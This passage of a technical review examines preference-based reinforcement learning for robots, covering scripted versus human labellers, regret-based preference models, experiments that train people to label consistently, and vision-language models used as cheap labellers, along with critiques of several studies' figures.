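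Lee and colleagues used these teachers to test two algorithms on two walking robots and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying teachers, and often did poorly with random choice or mistakes. On the harder walking task, which uses a four-legged robot, skips and ties led to better policies than a perfect teacher that always picked a winner. A forced choice between two nearly equal segments may teach the reward model a difference that hardly matters. Both algorithms collected new data during training, so the size of these effects may differ with a fixed dataset.

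*Residual Reward Models* points out that random choice mainly affects close comparisons, while mistakes affect easy and hard pairs equally. With β = 1, the random teacher also follows exactly the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes, but a teacher that makes mistakes does not. If one segment's reward sum is larger by 10, the formula predicts a label favoring the other segment about once in 22,000 comparisons, but a teacher with ε = 0.1 gives one in every ten. The reward model can reduce its loss on those labels only by shrinking its estimate of the real difference between the segments.

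All these teachers start from the task reward. With random choice, or with mistakes in fewer than half of the answers, they still prefer the segment with the larger sum most of the time, so neither kind of error can explain a case where most people prefer the segment with the smaller sum. Short-sightedness can explain such a case, but only by weighting the same rewards differently. None of these teachers can represent a person who cares about something the task reward leaves out.

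### Why people choose differently

Kim and colleagues show examples of such disagreements. In one AntMaze pair, the human labeller considered which way the four-legged robot was heading, and the scripted teacher did not. In another pair, one robot was closer to the goal but had flipped over. The scripted teacher preferred the flipped robot, while the human preferred the other one. The human's choice makes sense because a flipped robot is unlikely to get any closer.

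The second example is odd because, according to the same paper, the AntMaze task reward is zero except within a fixed distance of the goal. A program using this reward would give both clips a total of zero unless one of the ants was already that close. Either the flipped ant was within that distance, or the teacher used a different reward that increases as the ant approaches the goal.

The written instructions also explain part of the disagreement. They give lower priority to an ant that is falling, hovering or moving away from the goal, even if it is closer to the goal than the other ant. Since the authors did the labelling themselves, these examples show a difference between two rules that researchers wrote, one for the benchmark and one for the labelling.

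A third pair shows a similar problem with the two-legged walker, whose task reward combines forward speed, a penalty for effort and a bonus for staying up. If a clip ends just as the walker tips over, most of the reward lost to the fall is lost after the clip, when the run is over and the walker receives no more reward. The clip's total reward can therefore be high, although a person watching can see that the walker is about to fall.

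Kim and colleagues also argue that people give extra weight to striking moments. They cite Daniel Kahneman's work on how people judge past experiences, and an eye-tracking study in which video game players took longer and moved their eyes more in situations that could lead to a large reward or penalty. The evidence is indirect, because the players were deciding what to do next and not comparing two recordings.

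Ties are another source of disagreement. A person can call two similar hops equal, but their summed rewards are almost never exactly the same. In AntMaze, by contrast, the task reward gives a tie whenever neither ant gets near the goal, while a person may clearly prefer the ant that is walking the right way. The measured agreement between people and a scripted teacher therefore depends partly on how researchers count ties.

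*Residual Reward Models* provides further evidence from a task in which a robot arm opens a window. The task reward depends on the window handle's distance from its target position and the robot hand's distance from the handle, but not on whether the movement looks smooth or direct. That helps to explain why most of the volunteers mentioned earlier preferred the lower-reward clip in some comparisons. The paper gives an example of this but doesn't report how often it happened, so it doesn't show that such majorities are common.

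Kim and colleagues measured how often human and scripted labels agreed. They describe the disagreement as "quite high" on all their tasks and conclude that tests with scripted teachers can be misleading.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people to compare short routes of a delivery van on a grid. They first taught participants exactly what earned or lost points, and excluded those who did badly on a test of the rules. One of the models they compared with people's answers was a scripted teacher, which always picks the route with more points. It matched 49% to 60% of people's choices in four groups whose answers the researchers did not try to influence.

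These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Routes of three moves often earn the same number of points, and counting such pairs as misses, if the researchers did so, would lower the percentages. For the group with the lowest figure, they had also chosen many of the pairs to bring out differences between models. But the result still matters because these participants knew the reward function. People can accept a reward function and still give labels that differ from the computed ones if they don't form their preferences by adding up the rewards.

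### Models of human preference

Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry formula in a form that assumes people compare sums of rewards. Two alternatives replace these sums with other quantities but convert the difference into a probability in the same way.

**Weighted, history-dependent reward.** Kim and colleagues replace the plain sum with a weighted one:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t w_t^0\, \hat r_t^0\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t w_t^1\, \hat r_t^1\right)}$$

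The reward r̂_t depends on everything in the segment up to step t, so the same position can get a different reward if the ant wandered before reaching it. The weight w_t depends on the whole segment, including later steps. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, the formula reduces to the ordinary one.

The Preference Transformer learns both the rewards and their weights from the labels. The first part of the network processes the segment in order and produces a summary of the history at each step. The second part turns each summary into a reward and compares the summaries to calculate the weights. The weights add up to 1, so a segment's score is a weighted average of its rewards.

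Suppose one clip has rewards of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −0.8, because the ant flips over at the end, and another has a reward of 0.2 at every step. With equal weights, the first clip averages 0.25 and wins. If the step with the flip gets a weight of 0.4 and the other three get 0.2 each, the first clip's score falls to 0.04 and the second clip wins.

On two recordings from the large maze, the learned weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal and when it flipped over. This fits the idea that people concentrate on striking moments, but the weights come from a network fitted to labels, and nobody measured what the labellers paid attention to. The weights help the network work out which steps explain a label, but they have no direct role in training the policy, which uses only the rewards r̂_t.

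**Regret.** The other alternative compares each segment with the best possible behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues credit it to a 2022 paper by Knox and others. The regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right]$$

V\*(s) is the return from a state if every later action is the best one. Q\*(s, a) is the return from taking action *a* first and acting perfectly after that. The difference is what the action gave away. A perfect segment has a regret of zero, and people should prefer the segment with less regret:

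$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(\text{regret}(\sigma^1) - \text{regret}(\sigma^0)\right)}$$

In one version of the van task, each move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the destination adds 50. Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination, so the best possible total is 45. On one route it makes three moves towards the destination, and on the other it makes three moves away and picks up a coin on the third.

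| Route | Points so far | Best points still available | Best total | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the destination | −3 | 48 | 45 | 0 |
| Away from it, with a coin | −2 | 42 | 40 | 5 |

A scripted teacher labels the second route as better because its summed reward is −2, compared with −3 for the first. The summed-reward formula gives the second route a 73% chance of being preferred, while the regret formula gives the first route a 99% chance. Most people would presumably choose the first route too, for the same reason that a labeller prefers an ant heading towards its goal.

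In the four groups mentioned above, a model that always picks the route with less regret agreed with 56% to 73% of people's answers. In every group, it matched more answers than the scripted teacher, which compares sums. This comparison comes from a small grid with simple rules, so regret may not explain people's choices between two hops equally well.

A third measure, change in expected return, adds the points earned to the value of the final state and subtracts the value of the starting state. If actions have predictable results, it ranks segments the same way as regret. The two differ when results depend on chance. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins ends up with more than expected, so change in expected return favours that outcome, but regret still counts the purchase as a bad decision.

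Regret is harder to use than summed reward because calculating it requires the value of perfect behaviour under a reward function that is still changing during training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to approximate it even on a small grid. Regret and summed reward predict the same preferences when two segments start in the same state, both run to the end of the task, and chance has no part in the outcome. Most preference data for language models compares single complete responses, so the choice between the two models makes little difference there.

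### Teaching people to answer as the formula predicts

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues kept the formula and tried to get people's answers to match it. In the van task, they tested three ways of influencing the answers, each against a control group.

In the first experiment, some participants saw the points each route had earned, and others saw each route's regret, called "opportunity cost". The instructions did not tell them to use the numbers. Each group had about 40 people, who each compared 35 to 50 pairs. The experiment tested whether people can be influenced at all. The method could not work in practice, because displaying the numbers requires the reward function that is supposed to be learned from the labels.

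In the second, participants learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised choosing by it and received feedback. They then compared 50 pairs without seeing any numbers. The question also changed from "Which path do you prefer?" to one that asked directly about the taught quantity. In a follow-up, participants received the same training on the van task and then gave labels on a different task, in which a spaceship flies to Earth.

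In the third experiment, only the question changed. One group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", to encourage them to add up points, and another was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", to encourage them to think about regret. The second and third experiments had only nine or ten people per group.

The table shows how often people's choices matched the model that the researchers wanted them to follow.

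| Method | Summed reward: control → influenced | Regret: control → influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new task | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers raised agreement with each model, and so did training them on the same task. On the new task, training worked for sums but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that calculating regret was tiring, and participants in the regret group reported more difficulty focusing (2.4 on a seven-point scale, against 1.2 in the other group). Changing the question moved people towards sums by about ten percentage points but had no measurable effect for regret. In a further test with random teleporting tunnels, new wordings did not significantly raise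 agreement with the models they were meant to encourage.

The large effects are convincing, but the smaller ones are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. Those tests treat every label as an independent observation, although each person gave about 50 labels and probably judged them consistently. The researchers also removed many participants who failed comprehension or attention checks, including 33 of 60 in the experiment on questions. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining participants in the two groups may have differed in more than their training.

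Closer agreement with a formula usually led to a better reward function. The researchers fitted rewards to the labels, and in most comparisons the resulting policy was nearly optimal more often with influenced labels than with control labels. Training people to follow sums was an exception on the original task, probably because the chosen pairs contained too little information. As described earlier for the hopper, comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine a constant bonus per step, and few of the pairs showed one route ending before the other. The results improved when the researchers added 50 such pairs with scripted labels.

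A more basic objection is that these methods change the preferences they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that the methods change only how people express a reward function, not the reward function itself. There is a good case for this, because a label is useful only if the learner interprets it correctly, and people who get a vague question will each apply some rule anyway, perhaps not the same one. Telling labellers which rule to use is like telling them which units to use for a measurement.

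The participants' own opinions weaken this defence for sums. On a scale where 7 means "always agreed", those who had learned to choose by points rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those who had learned regret rated theirs at 6.3. Many of the first group's labels probably recorded what people had been told to choose, not what they thought was better. A labeller who follows the points training perfectly will prefer the van that turns away for a coin, as a scripted teacher does, and the label loses the information about direction and intent that was a reason for asking a person.

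The experiments can't show whether training changes a person's own preferences, because the researchers gave participants the reward function. Someone judging a robot in their own kitchen would have no such function to apply. Training people to think about regret seems less likely to distort their answers, since they already tend to choose by regret and mostly agree with the rule. But it also achieved less, with a gain of about seven percentage points on the task people had practised and none on the new one.

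## Labels from AI models for control tasks

An AI model can label thousands of pairs using only the recordings and a written description of the task. It can replace people only if it mostly chooses as they would, and few studies of control tasks have measured how often it does.

### Comparing single images

Venkataraman, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback*, present Offline RL-VLM-F, which adapts an online method called RL-VLM-F to fixed datasets. The labeller is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and responds in text. The process has five steps:

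1. A program draws random pairs of images from the offline dataset.
2. The vision-language model receives both images with a description of the task, and writes an analysis of how well each image achieves the goal.
3. A second request includes this analysis and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, and −1 if there is no discernible difference.
4. The program drops the pairs marked −1 and fits a reward model to the rest with the Bradley–Terry formula.
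5. The reward model scores the whole dataset, and IQL trains a policy on those scores.

Each "segment" here is a single image, which is enough when a still picture shows progress, as with a half-open drawer. A single image would not be enough for the hopper, because it doesn't show speed.

The simulated tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer, pushing a ball into a goal and straightening a rope. Each task had three datasets, recorded from random actions, a partly trained policy and an expert. For these tests, the researchers reused labels that an older model, Gemini-1.0-Pro, had produced for the online method. The table shows success rates for two of the tasks, averaged over three seeds. In the "constant reward" column, IQL received the same reward at every step, so the reward contained no information about the task.

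| Task and dataset | AI labels | Task reward | Constant reward | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, random | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Drawer, medium | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Drawer, expert | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ball, random | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Ball, medium | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Ball, expert | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The labels made a large difference on random data, which contained little behavior worth copying. On the other datasets, policies that used no labels did about as well as those that did, so only the results on random data are much use for judging label quality.

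The team also tested the whole process on a real robot that pulls a sleeve up a person's arm. The dataset held 485 attempts, including failures, from an earlier study with people. GPT-4o compared 4,000 pairs of camera images, and the reward model then learned to predict its labels from 3D point clouds of the garment and arm. In the tests, a manikin and a second robot's arm replaced the person. On the manikin, the policy covered about 90% of the arm, as did DP3, a method that copies demonstrations. On the robot arm, whose shape was unlike anything in the dataset, the policy covered 83% on average and DP3 covered 32%, over 15 trials each.

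DP3 copies failures along with successes, which probably explains part of the gap. The result is good evidence that AI labels can produce a useful reward for a task that is hard to score by formula. It doesn't show how AI labels compare with human labels, because the team didn't train a policy on human labels.

### Comparing short segments

*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLARE, which differs from Offline RL-VLM-F in two ways. PLARE gives the vision-language model, Gemini, the first, middle and last frames of each segment, so the labels can reflect some of the movement. It then trains the policy directly on those labels, without a reward model.

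The training loss comes from an earlier method called contrastive preference learning. For a preferred segment σ⁺ and a rejected one σ⁻, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{S(\sigma^+)}}{e^{S(\sigma^+)} + e^{\lambda S(\sigma^-)}}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

S(σ) is higher when the policy is more likely to take the actions recorded in the segment, and α sets its scale. This is the Bradley–Terry loss with log-probabilities in place of rewards, much as in DPO.

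The constant λ sets how much the rejected segment counts in the loss. Suppose S is −2 for the preferred segment and −3 for the rejected one. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.313, and it stays at 0.313 if both values fall by 2. The policy could therefore make all the recorded actions unlikely without penalty. With λ = 0.5, the same change raises the loss from 0.974 to 1.701, which discourages the policy from drifting from the data.

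Luu and colleagues tested PLARE on four simulated robot-arm tasks. Each dataset had 2,500 episodes, about half of them successful, and Gemini compared 10,000 pairs per task. The table gives success rates in percent over four seeds, taken from the best stretch of training. RL-VLM-F used the same Gemini labels to fit a reward model for IQL. The last column shows results for contrastive preference learning with the benchmark's own correct labels.

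| Task | Behavioural cloning | RL-VLM-F | PLARE | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Slide a plate to a goal | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Open a safe door | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Average | 51.9 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 |

The AI labels improved on copying by about two thirds as much as correct labels did. Most of the shortfall came from the puck and door tasks.

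PLARE also had the highest success rates when a real robot arm was tested on picking up a banana and opening a drawer. The team collected 100 episodes by remote control and asked Gemini for 1,000 comparisons. Each method had only ten trials, too few to distinguish methods with similar success rates.

### Comparing text descriptions

A language model can also judge behaviour from a text description. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic, 2026) used gpt-4.1-nano, a small and cheap model, to label pairs of segments from a simulated crossroads. A template turned the simulator's numbers into sentences about the current green light, the density of traffic and the queue in each lane. The model assessed both segments against every objective, then answered 1 or 2 to pick the better one, or 0 if it was unsure. On average, 44% of the answers were 0, and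 the program dropped those pairs. Training was online, so the policy kept producing new segments to label.

In the first experiment, the instructions were to lower emissions with little or no loss of traffic flow. The resulting policy did better than policies trained on flow alone or emissions alone. It came close to a policy trained on a weighted sum of the two, with emissions of about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with 60 under the weighted-sum policy. Finding good weights for that sum had taken a search over nine settings.

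However, the template also included the number of vehicles that had just passed and the amount of carbon they had emitted. These are the two quantities in the weighted sum, so the model could choose by weighing two given numbers. In this experiment, it worked much like a scripted teacher whose weights were expressed in words.

The second experiment shows why that can be useful. Traffic flow was almost equal in both directions when the instructions were to balance it. The north–south share rose to 58% when the instructions were to prioritize that direction because of buses, and to 77% when they were to aim for high north–south flow because of possible emergency vehicles.

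A text-only judge receives only the information that the template includes. If an ambulance is waiting and the description has no entry for ambulances, the ambulance can't affect the label.

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from a task in which a robot arm opens a door. GPT-4o judged the same recordings twice, once from lists of positions and actions and once from selected frames. It detected from the lists that one arm hesitated and drifted backwards before succeeding, which the frames did not reveal. But it missed that another gripper was touching the hinge side of the door instead of the handle. In a different pair, it judged from the lists that both arms had opened the door, although the frames clearly showed that only one had.

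The team chose these cases as illustrations, but also compared both judges with expert labels on 200 pairs from a button-pressing task. The image judge was generally more accurate when the frames differed more, and the text judge when the movements differed more. Giving one model both kinds of input led to poor policies. The team had more success querying a text judge and an image judge separately and combining their answers with rules based on confidence and the type of difference between the recordings.

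### How often the labels are right

Luu and colleagues checked Gemini's labels against the benchmark's correct ones. About 70% were right on three tasks and 81% on the plate task, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Gemini labeled 3% of the drawer pairs and 36% of the plate pairs as equal. Dropping these ties raised PLARE's success rate by one to five percentage points per task, a small gain given the variation between seeds.

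An error rate of 20–30% can make the trained policies much worse. Venkataraman and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels computed from the task reward and trained policies on the result. They describe their system as robust to this level of error, and it was on the pole-balancing task. But success fell from 0.95 with the task reward itself to 0.52 on the medium drawer data, and from 0.30 to 0.15 on the random ball data. The AI labels produced better policies than the partly reversed ones on both datasets, so fewer than a quarter of the AI labels may have been wrong, or their errors may have done less harm than random ones.

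Smaller models can be much less accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) tested two models that run on a single graphics card. For each task, the models labelled every pair from a set of 100 images, in both orders. A label was correct if it favoured the image in which the object was closer to its goal, with the gripper's distance from the object as a tie-breaker. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 60–75% of the time on three kitchen tasks. Ovis2-16B was right 48–59% of the time on four simpler-looking tasks, where always choosing the first image would have scored 49.5%.

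Ovis2's main problem was a bias towards whichever image came second. On a window-opening task, it chose the first image only 639 times in 10,000. Its two answers about a pair are consistent only if it chooses the first image in one order and the second in the other, so at most 639 of the 4,950 different pairs (13%) could have consistent answers. Querying each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers would expose this bias, but would require twice as many queries.

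The best evidence on how often AI labels agree with human judgments comes from a study that used the labels to rank trained policies, not to train them. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had three people compare 200 pairs of robot videos and took the majority choice. Eight open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, made the same comparisons by describing each video and then comparing the descriptions. The models agreed with the majority on 78% to 87% of pairs from a standard set of simulated tasks, and on 88.5% to 93% of pairs from a simulation modelled on a real robot. In the second simulation, 91.5% of the models' choices stayed the same when the order of the videos was swapped.

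The higher figures may partly reflect easier pairs, because in the second setting three of the six robot policies succeeded in more than half their trials and the other three almost never succeeded. The study doesn't report how often the three people agreed with one another, so it is unclear how much better the models could have done.

*$R^3$* (2026) compared newer models with individual people in a smaller test. Three people and three models scored 100 responses that a robot's reasoning model gave to prompts. Qwen3.5 matched the human majority on 90 responses, Gemini 3.6 Flash on 91 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 93. Individual people matched it on an average of 94.7, although each person's own scores counted toward the majority. By this measure the best model was almost as reliable as a single person, but scoring a response is a different task from comparing two recordings of movement.

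Newer models are not this accurate on every kind of material. In *VGI-Bench* (2026), people ranked AI-generated videos by progress on a task, rule violations and overall correctness. The automatic scores predicted 73.2% of more than 1,100 human preferences with Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, and 64.3% with GPT-5-mini. Researchers therefore need to measure accuracy again whenever they change the model or the kind of material.

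The evidence on how prompt wording affects the labels is mostly indirect. Müller and Kudenko rewrote the descriptions of two kitchen tasks, for example to tell the model that the light switch was on a panel above the stove. Luu and colleagues described the puck task as minimising a distance, which comes close to writing a reward function in English. In a later paper, *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Luu's group notes that such methods need carefully crafted prompts.

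In the dressing task, GPT-4o sometimes failed to detect from the camera's angle that the robot was holding the garment, and classified the person as already dressed. It once reported a hanger that wasn't there. It also gave unreliable labels for images taken close together, so the team compared only frames taken further apart. The team described individual errors but did not measure how accuracy changes with the camera view.

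### What a label costs

*PRIMT* puts the cost of labelling one simulated robot-arm task with GPT-4o, using RL-VLM-F's approach, at about $84 for 20,000 labels, or 0.4 cents each. It estimates that crowd workers would charge 5 to 10 cents per label, or $1,000 to $2,000 in total. Switching PRIMT's own system to the smaller GPT-4o-mini cut the cost by 94%, but performance fell by 16–26%.

Zhao and colleagues report a cost of only $0.10 to $0.20 for about 20,000 traffic labels. Their count of 1 to 2 million tokens seems too low, because it works out to 50 to 100 tokens per label and their example description of a single segment is longer than that. Even at ten times the reported price, the labels would cost at most $2.

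AI models do not always label faster than people. Gemini took about ten hours to make PLARE's 10,000 comparisons, or 3.6 seconds each, which is close to the time people needed in Kompatscher and colleagues' study. But a model can run overnight and answer many requests in parallel.

The savings also depend on how many labels a task needs. In the later work by Luu's group, ordinary reward learning with scripted labels needed about 50 to 100 labels to match the task reward on D4RL's running robots, and about 1,000 on robot-arm tasks. If human labels were equally informative, they would cost $2.50 to $10 for a running robot and $50 to $100 for a robot arm at *PRIMT*'s prices. Writing and checking a prompt could cost more than the human labels it replaces.

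### Testing the claim that AI labels replace people

*PRIMT* claims performance close to that of human feedback at less than a tenth of the cost, but the policies in its "human" comparison learned from a scripted teacher. Only the cost estimate refers to people. The result therefore shows that the system performed nearly as well as training on scripted labels, which Kim and colleagues found often differ from human ones.

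Most of the other studies have a similar gap:

| Study | Did AI judgements train a policy? | Checked against a known reward or correct labels? | Checked against people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkataraman and colleagues | Yes, offline | No, only the policies | No |
| Luu and colleagues | Yes, offline | Yes | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes, online | No, only the policies | No |
| Müller and Kudenko | Yes, online | Yes | No |
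| *PRIMT* | Yes, online | Yes | 200 pairs from one task |
| *R2S-Eval* | No | No, only the policy rankings | Yes |
| *$R^3$* | Yes, as scores for responses | No | Yes |
| *VGI-Bench* | No | No | Yes |

None of these studies trained one policy on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs of recordings, which would compare the two kinds of label directly. Neither of the two offline studies checked whether its labels agreed with human judgments.

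Accuracy against a known reward can't fill this gap, because people sometimes prefer the recording with the lower reward, and a model whose label matched theirs would then be marked wrong.

The case for AI labels is strongest when the goal is easy to describe and visible in a picture, as in tasks involving a drawer or a sleeve. AI labels can also be combined with labels from a more reliable source. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends only uncertain pairs to a more reliable labeller, and reports up to 80% fewer such requests.

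AI labelling is weaker when people's preferences are hard to put into words. A person who wants a sleeve to go on gently can recognise a rough movement on video without having thought about it beforehand. For an AI model's labels to reflect the same preference, someone has to write it into the task description or hope that the model applies it by default.

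## Policies trained on human labels and on scripted labels

Five studies published between 2023 and 2026 compare human and scripted labels directly, at least in part, by training policies on the same recordings with the same algorithm and changing only the source of the labels. Policies trained on the two kinds of label usually score similarly. Where the scores differ by a lot, the kind of label that produces the better policy often changes when the researchers switch to another reward model or training algorithm.

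### The largest offline comparison

Yuan and colleagues published the largest of these comparisons in 2024. They trained policies on 24 D4RL datasets, using either crowd labels or labels from a scripted teacher. They combined each kind of label with two reward models (the small network and the transformer described earlier) and three training algorithms. They also trained policies on the task reward itself. The table shows normalised scores, averaged over three seeds and over all datasets of each type.

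| Algorithm and tasks | Task reward | Small network: scripted | Small network: crowd | Transformer: scripted | Transformer: crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, running robots | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| IQL, mazes | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| IQL, robot hand | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| CQL, running robots | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL, mazes | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
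| CQL, robot hand | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| TD3BC, running robots | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| TD3BC, mazes | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.8 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| TD3BC, robot hand | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

With IQL, policies trained on scripted labels score higher than those trained on crowd labels in all six comparisons, but only by 0.4 to 4.1 points. The largest lead comes almost entirely from one dataset, in which an expert robot hand hammers a nail. Policies trained on scripted labels scored 127.4 there, while those trained on crowd labels averaged 91.2, with a standard deviation of 62.3 between runs. Two runs near 127 and one near 19 would produce those figures, so a single failed run probably explains the gap. Without this dataset, the robot-hand averages are 44.2 with scripted labels and 44.1 with crowd labels.

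Whether scripted or crowd labels work better with TD3BC depends on the reward model. On the running robots, scripted labels score 23 points higher with the small network, but crowd labels score 8 points higher with the transformer. Unstable training explains part of the 23-point gap. On one walker dataset, for example, the three runs with crowd labels averaged 74.5 with a standard deviation of 59.1. The 8-point gap comes almost entirely from two of the nine datasets. The other TD3BC results are of little use because the algorithm failed on most of the maze and robot-hand datasets with every kind of reward.

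With CQL, policies trained on crowd labels outperform those trained on scripted labels in four of the six comparisons. Across all three algorithms, the policies trained on scripted labels do better in 11 of 18, which is close to an even split. The 18 results are not independent, because they reuse the same recordings and labels. The maze results also deserve less weight because of the AntMaze bug described earlier.

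Some of the published figures look like copying errors. TD3BC's task-reward scores on the three walker datasets match IQL's to the last digit, including the standard deviations. On hopper-medium-replay, the score for IQL with scripted labels and a transformer, 64.42 ± 21.52, also appears as TD3BC's task-reward score. The published average for that column fits a score of about 59 better. Neither problem changes which kind of label leads, but differences of a point or two between columns are not reliable.

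Yuan and colleagues conclude that crowd labels achieve "competitive performance" compared with scripted ones in most environments. That is a fair description of IQL, which had the most consistent results, but it is too favorable to TD3BC with the small network, where policies trained on crowd labels scored 23 points lower on the running robots than those trained on scripted labels. They also call the results competitive with well-designed rewards, but with IQL and the small network, policies trained on crowd labels scored about eight points lower on the running robots than policies trained on the task reward. Policies trained on scripted labels lost almost exactly as much, so most of that loss comes from learning through comparisons rather than from using human labels.

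One reason the results are so close may be that workers followed written rules about distance and stability, which the task reward also measures. On four datasets of running robots, Yuan and colleagues found that the reward learned from the labels correlated strongly with the hand-designed one.

### Games and driving

In the same study, crowd labels did better on five Atari games and three driving tasks. The table shows average scores for the games, which used a discrete-action version of CQL, and success rates for the driving tasks, which used IQL. Each figure is an average over three seeds, with the standard deviation.

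| Task | Task reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |
| Driving: cruising | 0.71 ± 0.03 | 0.55 ± 0.01 | 0.62 ± 0.03 |
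| Driving: left turn | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.03 |
| Driving: cars cutting in | 0.85 ± 0.04 | 0.81 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.03 |

Policies trained on crowd labels had a higher average score than those trained on scripted labels in every game, but the difference was larger than the variation between runs only in Breakout and Qbert. In Breakout, the crowd-label policies scored less than half as much as policies trained on the task reward, although Yuan and colleagues describe the two as comparable.

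The paper suggests that people notice details that a simple reward function misses. However, the instructions for Breakout, Enduro and Qbert told workers to prefer the clip with the higher score, which gave them little reason to consider such details. Another possible explanation is that players may score few points or none in a short Breakout clip. A program then has almost nothing to compare, while a person can see which player is about to lose the ball.

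In driving, crowd labels led to an average success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.63 for scripted labels. Three quarters of that difference comes from the left turn. When cars cut in, the two kinds of label did equally well.

The driving reward helps to explain the result on the left turn. It sums eight terms, including the distance covered in each step, a penalty of 40 for a collision and a small time penalty. Suppose one car drives for five seconds at 10 metres per second and then hits the car in front. If distance counts in metres, the car gets about 50 points for distance and loses 40 for the crash, for a total of about 10. A second car waits in the correct lane for five seconds and scores zero, because its small lane bonus cancels the time penalty. A scripted teacher therefore labels the first clip as better, while a crowd worker prefers the second because the instructions put avoiding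 a collision ahead of speed.

Yuan and colleagues show a similar run, in which the car trained on the task reward fails to slow down at the intersection and hits the vehicle ahead, while the car trained on crowd labels stops, waits and completes the turn. They describe the crowd-label policies as more conservative, but average speeds support that only for cruising, where the crowd-label car drove at 12.6 and the task-reward car at 13.7. On the left turn, the crowd-label car was slightly faster.

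### Other learning methods

In 2023, An and colleagues had compared three learning methods on the same human labels, using 100 to 500 pairs per dataset and five seeds. Two methods used Kim and colleagues' transformer reward model, one with CQL and the other with IQL. The third was An and colleagues' own DPPO, which has no reward model. The table shows average normalised scores, with results for training on the task reward for reference.

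| Tasks | Task reward, CQL | Task reward, IQL | Human labels, CQL | Human labels, IQL | Human labels, DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running robots | 85.1 | 82.7 | 62.2 | 67.8 | 78.8 |
| Robot hand with a pen | 43.3 | 52.6 | 25.0 | 48.0 | 75.7 |
| Kitchen | 11.8 | 54.7 | 13.2 | 44.1 | 51.0 |

With the same labels, scores on the running robots differed by up to 17 points between methods. By comparison, IQL's scores with crowd and scripted labels differed by less than one point in Yuan and colleagues' study.

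An and colleagues repeated the experiment with scripted labels. DPPO again had the highest average. DPPO and IQL performed similarly to how they had with human labels, but CQL did much worse. A researcher who tested only with scripted labels would have picked the same best method but underestimated CQL.

Yuan and colleagues' results for the same pairing of a transformer with CQL also favor crowd labels, but the evidence is thin. The 3.6-point lead on the running robots comes entirely from hopper-medium-replay, where CQL scored 53.0 with crowd labels and 2.1 with scripted ones.

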